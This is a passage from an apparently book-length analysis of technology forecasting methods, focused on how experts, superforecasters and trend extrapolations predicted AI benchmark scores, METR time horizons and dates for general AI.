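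The most successful long-range forecast was pessimistic. In 1989 a government committee that Holdren chaired concluded that large-scale commercial use of magnetic fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. That is still right after 37 years. It was easier to forecast than a date for success, because every delay in physics, engineering or funding made it more likely to be right.

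## Expert panels, surveys and forecasting tournaments

The members of Holdren's committee had to estimate their date for commercial fusion from what they knew about physics, engineering and money, because no formula could have produced it. Forecasters turn to expert judgement when they can neither calculate a ceiling nor extend a trend, and some prefer it even when they have a long price record.

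### How to collect judgement

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask one expert, but the answer then depends on which expert. The statistician Nate Silver predicted in a podcast that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Cowen was much closer. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Both men were well informed, so a listener could not have chosen between them by reputation. People who simply extended the trend had also predicted that AI would catch up in 2026 or 2027 (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

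In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over repeated rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. It stops a senior or talkative member from dominating, but answers can converge because people with unusual views give in. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, is running an online Delphi study on how human-level AI could affect society by 2035. In *Deadline extended*, Di Berardo (2026) invites panellists to return, look at the group's views and refine their own.

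Surveys reach more people but usually don't let them discuss their answers, and the wording of a question can change the result greatly. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should have been no later than the first.

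In a tournament, forecasters give probabilities and the organisers score them by a fixed rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took up the study of expert judgement after noticing in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later ran large tournaments for the American intelligence agencies and called the most accurate 2% of participants superforecasters. The usual rule is the Brier score:

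score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the score rewards both calibration and resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who answers 50% to every question may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

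Prediction markets pool judgement through prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, its price in dollars should be about the probability that buyers give the event. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million such forecasts in 12 fields and found that the probabilities closely matched how often events happened. But forecasts in some important fields were systematically too high or too low, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good forecasts of AI.

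### What people anchor on

People who estimate an unknown number tend to start from one they already have, called an anchor, and adjust it too little. A theoretical ceiling can serve as an anchor. When there is no known ceiling, forecasters often anchor on the recent past. OpenAI's language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in 2020 and only 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored over 75%.

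Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explains how he uses the recent past in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He was predicting the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and he judged that it was doubling every year. That gives

0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027

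0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030

He gave exactly those forecasts. Before settling on them, he imagined that he had been wrong and worked out why, an exercise called a pre-mortem. For example, a serious accident might bring stricter regulation, or Tesla might suddenly convert a large fleet of existing cars.

Mayland's 2027 figure was far below the experts' median of 7.3%, which he thinks is because he gave more weight to regulation and other practical barriers. Forecasters also commonly anchor on known obstacles, which tends to make their forecasts too low because they can list the obstacles but not the inventions that will remove them. Newcomb made that mistake when he could not see how a fast aeroplane would land.

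When people have little else to go on, they choose round numbers, such as Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was 50 years away or the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Survey organisers add to the problem by asking about years such as 2030 and 2040, which suggest a time scale to respondents.

### How often old forecasts came true

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the historian George Wise compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical knowledge improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions about a technology's social effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself.

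The best-known list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight reviewers to grade the list. The reviewers judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications had, compared with less than 50% in every other field. The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, graded the list again on his blog, Andy Hinesight, and got similar results.

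Computing may have scored high partly because of how Kahn and Wiener worded the forecasts. A prediction that something will exist by 2000 counts as correct whether it arrives in 1999 or 1975, so forecasters can underestimate a fast-moving field and still score well. The economist John Kay suggests that this happened. In *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), he argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

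Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar pattern in 2018. They asked experts to grade forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Overall accuracy was high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as the power of weapons.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether a forecast's accuracy depended on its method or on eight other features, such as its source. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were best at predicting when something would happen. Experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, though often at the wrong time. The comparison probably favours quantitative methods, because they require a record of measurements,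 and technologies with such a record may be easier to forecast anyway.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later extended this work to longer-range forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the study to find out how far it could trust the forecasts it used in choosing what to fund.

### Why hit rates prove little

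Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, reviewed this research in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found little of value in it. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, and few give a probability, so nobody can tell confident predictions from guesses. Forecasts can also seldom be compared with a simple method, which matters because a forecaster who gets 30% right on surprising inventions may be far more useful than one who gets 95% right by predicting only what is nearly certain.

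Graders can also disagree widely about the same person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 correct. The programmer Dan Luu gave him 7% in *Futurist predictions*, partly because Kurzweil tends to interpret the facts in his own favour. The two may have counted different predictions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Muehlhauser's criticism is mostly right, but if fewer than half of the events on the 1967 list happened, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in calling them "very likely", on any ordinary reading of the phrase. Coefficient Giving's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from The Year 2000* also found Albright's grading method reasonable.

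Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) avoided most of these problems in a study of energy costs. They collected cost ranges that experts had forecast in earlier years and produced ranges for the same technologies with statistical models based on Moore's law and Wright's law. The models used only data from before each forecast. They compared both sets of ranges with actual costs in 2019.

For almost every technology, costs fell further than either the experts or the models had predicted. But the models were closer, and their ranges included the actual cost more often. Solar module prices followed the same pattern, falling faster than Farmer and Lafond's random walk predicted and much faster than the International Energy Agency predicted.

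### Forecasts of AI test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. They also underestimated the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, predicting 57% when the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated how much AI would improve at recognising images altered to fool it.

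According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the best-calibrated forecasts of these benchmarks between 2021 and 2023 were Steinhardt's own and the combined forecasts of users on the forecasting website Metaculus. The paid forecasters underestimated progress the most.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions and tried to improve one another's (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

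By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the average probability each group had given to what happened in AI. QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
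| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but they may simply have been more optimistic about technology. On climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, the experts did worse. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

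Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume no change or to assume that the current trend would continue. Even the median forecast did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that these rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

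### Newer results from the expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Most of its questions are still open, but early results suggest that the panel's forecasts of AI have also been too low.

In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the section contained only 15 problems, of which the leading models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems.

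The next survey to produce an early result ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for forecasts of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system is expected to complete with a given probability, here 80%. When the survey opened, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

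The panel's median estimate for when the horizon would also reach eight hours was 2030. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, but an increase from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 is a doubling only every two and a half to three years. Unless the two medians came from different experts, the panel expected progress to slow sharply within months, although the data showed no sign of a slowdown.

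In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

AI systems solved two of them within about fourteen months. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

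Neither can make the panel's 2027 forecast come true, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Mayland had noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027. The 20% chance by 2030 now looks much too low, since an early result leaves time for the required wait.

Metaculus users' forecasts were no better. In November 2025, their median date for anyone to solve the next Millennium problem was September 2031, on a related question listed on the page for *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). The 20 people then forecasting Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of June 2035, although that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

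### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Luck could explain some of these errors. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If the scores were bound to rise together, the chance of all four results would be that of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Luck alone is a poor explanation, though, because Steinhardt's forecasters had already missed in the same direction.

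Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can also make them look too low. Suppose people estimate the chance that something will happen by 2035. If it happens in 2026, researchers can score the question immediately, but otherwise they have to wait until it happens or the deadline passes. Anyone scoring such questions in 2026 therefore sees mostly early arrivals, and even perfect forecasts look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus. In a dataset of 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events, the observed frequency of events rose by 1.47 percentage points when the analysis included 35 that had happened ahead of their deadlines.

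The panel's early results on programming, time horizons and mathematics all have this bias, as does the Olympiad question. But the forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were also too low, even though those questions had fixed dates.

Forecasters disagree so much because they lack anchors. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. But a lack of anchors should produce errors in both directions, so it doesn't explain why the AI forecasts were usually too low.

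The forecasters' own reasons explain the direction better. Those who gave Millennium problems a low chance pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years, and argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while the prize problems need new ideas that current systems could not produce. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland gave this statement more weight than anything else and put the chance by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. He was surprised that others had not done the same, and suggested that some had never seen the statement.

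Slow updating is a less convincing explanation, because many forecasters do change their minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and her colleagues, the date by which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a similar change. In 2025 de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed bad at producing new insights. A year later, after they had solved important open problems in mathematics, he thought they were close to competing. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his view.

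The panel seems to have made a different error in its time-horizon forecasts. The experts started from the latest figure and allowed for rapid progress over the next few months, but assumed it would then slow. An S-curve fitted to early data produces the same error by placing the ceiling too low.

### Dates for AI that outperforms professionals

The most widely quoted forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the panel defines strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

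Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each considered 80% likely. Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. The experts also put a quarter of the probability on dates before 2040, so the median alone overstates their confidence in a distant date.

The same kinds of forecaster underestimated AI on short-term questions, so it is reasonable to move these dates somewhat earlier. But better test scores don't directly show how soon a system will handle every part of a job at an acceptable cost. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also showed no consistent relation to views about risks up to 2100, so the views of the best short-term forecasters can't resolve disagreements about the long term.

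Discussion has not settled the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument in that tournament barely changed either side's views. Fisher and Severini would expect this, because they trace the disagreement partly to differing views on whether machines can be intelligent at all and on how far ahead anyone can predict.

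A partial test will come in 2030. One question from the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI existed. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

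## Extending AI capability trends on scales without an upper bound

Many of the AI questions in those tournaments and surveys concerned test scores, which can't exceed 100%. Scores on any one test must level off however fast AI improves, so anyone who keeps extending the trend will eventually predict an impossible score. METR and the research organisation Epoch AI have each built a scale with no highest value, so that forecasters can keep extending the trend.

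### Why exam scores follow an S-curve

The best AI system scored 8% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. The newer model could use tools, which may account for some of the gain. A straight line through the two scores passes 100% in the summer of 2027.

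Forecasters can avoid that absurdity by converting scores to odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds rose from 8/92, or 0.087, to 74.2/25.8, or 2.9. Their natural logarithm rose by 3.5 in 22 months, or about 1.9 a year. The table shows what happens if that rate continues.

| Date | Log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | −2.4 | 8% |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | 74% |
| November 2027 | 3.0 | 95% |
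| November 2028 | 4.9 | 99% |

The score gains 66 points in the first 22 months, 21 in the next year and 4 in the year after, although its log odds rise steadily throughout. The score follows a logistic curve and slows only because it cannot exceed 100%.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. The difference between two systems' scores then depends on a few questions, some of which may have mistakes in the answer key. A harder benchmark solves that problem, but forecasters then have to start a new record of scores.

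### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is a task length, and tasks can always be longer, so the scale has no upper bound. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks it uses involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.

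METR then fits a curve for each system:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the chance that the AI succeeds at it. α reflects the system's ability, and β is how much the log odds of success fall when the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

This logistic curve describes how success falls with task length for one system at one date, so it doesn't imply that time horizons will level off as newer systems arrive.

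OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, illustrates the formula. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that β is about 0.56 and α about 4.0, which gives the following chances of success.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
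| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster.

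The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% one, so the two are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warned in January that a system that improves on tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% time horizon. The improvement flattens the system's curve, which reduces the predicted success on shorter tasks even if the system does them as well as before.

METR published its first results in March 2025 and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems. The measured growth rate depends on which tasks are included and which year the trend starts from.

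| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set | Growth per year, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest systems from before 2023, so the "larger set" figure since 2019 uses their old estimates. For later systems, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line through them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But forecasters also have to choose a starting year before extending the trend, and that choice makes a bigger difference than the task set.

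### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to jointly estimate how hard questions are and how able the test-takers are. The index can compare two AI systems that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other systems' scores link their benchmarks.

A capability scale built from several tests can keep rising as long as somebody writes harder tests that the best current systems partly pass. Suppose system A scores 50% on an old test and system B scores 95%. On a newer, harder test, B scores 10% and system C scores 50%. If both tests separate strong systems from weak ones equally well, B's log odds of a correct answer are 2.9 higher than A's, and C's are 2.2 higher than B's, so C's are 5.1 higher than A's. On the old test, C would score about 99.4%,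 which is too close to the ceiling to measure the gap reliably.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares the two scales. METR's scale ties ability to human working time, which people can understand without training in statistics. Epoch AI's scale doesn't, so it can include many more kinds of test, but its points have no everyday meaning. Its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 174 is not 3% better than one of 169. Forecasters can only compare a gain in points with earlier gains.

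### Testing the seven-month trend

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) quotes a prediction from METR's first report that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from one-hour tasks in February 2025 to month-long tasks takes 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each gives the middle of 2029.

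The first year of that forecast is now easy to check. The leading system in February 2025 was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about one hour. A seven-month doubling gives

1 hour × 2^(12/7) = 3.3 hours

by February 2026, and a four-month doubling gives

1 hour × 2^(12/4) = 8 hours

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from one hour to 12 in a year is a doubling every 3.3 months. The low end of the interval implies a doubling every five months, and the high end implies one every two months.

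The starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, is also uncertain, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its own, the time horizon only tripled, which is slightly slower than METR's seven-month trend. But both estimates would have to be far off in opposite directions, so it is much more likely that the trend was too slow.

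The faster pace had already been noticed in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. As with DNA sequencing, a forecaster who averaged over the whole record missed a change of slope, but this time a forecast from the recent trend was more accurate.

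### The S-curve and its implied ceiling

Ge and colleagues argue that a plateau fits METR's data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

They don't state a ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so

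ceiling ≈ 2 × 103 = 206 minutes

The fitted curve need not pass exactly between those two systems, so this means roughly three and a half hours.

By the time Ge and colleagues published in February 2026, METR had estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the interval ran from about 1.8 to 21 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the ceiling, though it came from the larger task set, which gives recent systems higher figures. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on that set, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about 5.4 hours, still less than half of 12. In May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours at 80% success for the early Mythos model, which is close to the S-curve's ceiling for 50% success.

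The S-curve had fit the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems. A 20% error is 36 minutes for a three-hour time horizon and less than a minute for GPT-4's. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 20% error counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. The S-curve also has three parameters, while the exponential has two.

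Another of the paper's models multiplies two S-curves. One represents the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text, and the other training in step-by-step reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Gains from the base model slowed in late 2024 while gains from reasoning took over, and the product of the two curves looked exponential throughout. The result is another envelope curve, with two technologies improving in turn. In the fitted model, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and progress then levels off unless somebody finds another breakthrough of similar size.

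That account of past growth is plausible, but its forecast was also too low. Until about July 2026, the two-part model stays close to METR's trend, which doubles every seven months and would rise from one hour to roughly five hours by then. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* supports their narrower point. It fitted four trend models to the same data, and all four matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. METR declines to fit an S-curve because it sees no slowdown in the data from which to estimate a ceiling.

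### Growth that is faster than exponential

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Forecasters who expect this usually reason that AI will speed up the research that improves AI.

A small change in the doubling time has little effect at first and an enormous one later. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. Then n doublings take

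40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Doublings | Growth | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 80 | 35 |

After the first year the two curves are about five weeks apart, a gap too small for any existing measurement to detect. After 40 months the faster curve reaches infinity. Henry Adams expected progress in general to do this too, but the idea is less absurd on the time-horizon scale, because an AI that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability.

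In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job between several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always break a project that takes years into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and complete projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but she expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

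The AI 2027 curve was too steep in its first year. A reply in tdo's discussion read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times the 25 minutes GPT-5 reached that August. Mythos was still below four hours in May 2026, at 3.1 hours. Another reply noted that the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. The actual top score was about 75%.

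Other forecasts of fast progress in 2025 also failed. ryan_greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August of that year, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved.

### Cotra's forecast and correction

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best system when she wrote was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a rate that would give just under 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

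Seven weeks later, in March, she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. METR had estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, halfway to her median with ten months to go. The estimate was uncertain, but the task set contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

If the 12-hour figure was right, even the old seven-month doubling time would give 32 hours by December, and a four-month doubling time would give 68. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, which requires doubling about every 3.3 months, the same rate as in the year to February. She was now extending the latest trend, whereas she had previously given most weight to the long-run one.

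Her forecast was much better constructed than most in this field. She gave a range as well as a median, explained how she had combined two trends, and published a correction as soon as the data changed. But her range was still too narrow, because giving equal weight in January to doubling times of seven and four months would have produced outcomes of about 16 and 37 hours. Those two outcomes almost fill her central range and leave little room for anything faster.

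Nobody can properly score Cotra's January forecast on the tasks METR was using when she made it. When METR added the early version of Mythos in May, it also added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives an indirect estimate, converted from the Epoch index, of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September. A system's 50% time horizon is always longer than its 80% one, so if the conversion is even roughly right, Cotra's January median was too low. The conversion doesn't show whether her March guess was right.

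### Faster growth in 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and put the doubling time at 3.6 months. This confirms that growth has been much faster than the original trend, at about tenfold a year compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time. But it is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had found in January for systems since 2024, so it gives little support to the idea that doubling times are getting shorter. The update used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

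The Epoch index has also risen faster than expected. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and up from the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same, which makes it less likely that the new record was a fluke.

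A METR investigation at Anthropic found a larger change. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI doing AI research. But the published report omits most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached that conclusion.

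The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, took the finding as a reason for earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the scenario reached five months later. The scenario was therefore too fast on time horizons in 2025 and apparently too slow on AI's effect on research in 2026. The second comparison matters more for the scenario's argument about faster-than-exponential growth, but it rests on one company and on mostly secret evidence.

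### Where the time-horizon scale becomes unreliable

Even a scale without an upper bound requires tasks long enough to test the best systems. When a system can complete nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is near or beyond the longest tasks, so few results help to estimate it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the uncertainty interval for the estimate was about three times the bottom. For Opus 4.6, it was more than 12 times the bottom, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

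Details of the analysis also affect estimates more at the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how its curve-fitting penalised extreme values. The correction cut the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older systems.

Longer tasks are expensive to create and to time. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the other lengths were estimates. The November update raised the measurement ceiling by adding tasks that METR expects to take people far longer, but these are still expensive to time.

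### Whether each doubling is equally hard

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is the same kind of step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty relates to the time humans need for it, without requiring difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of that time.

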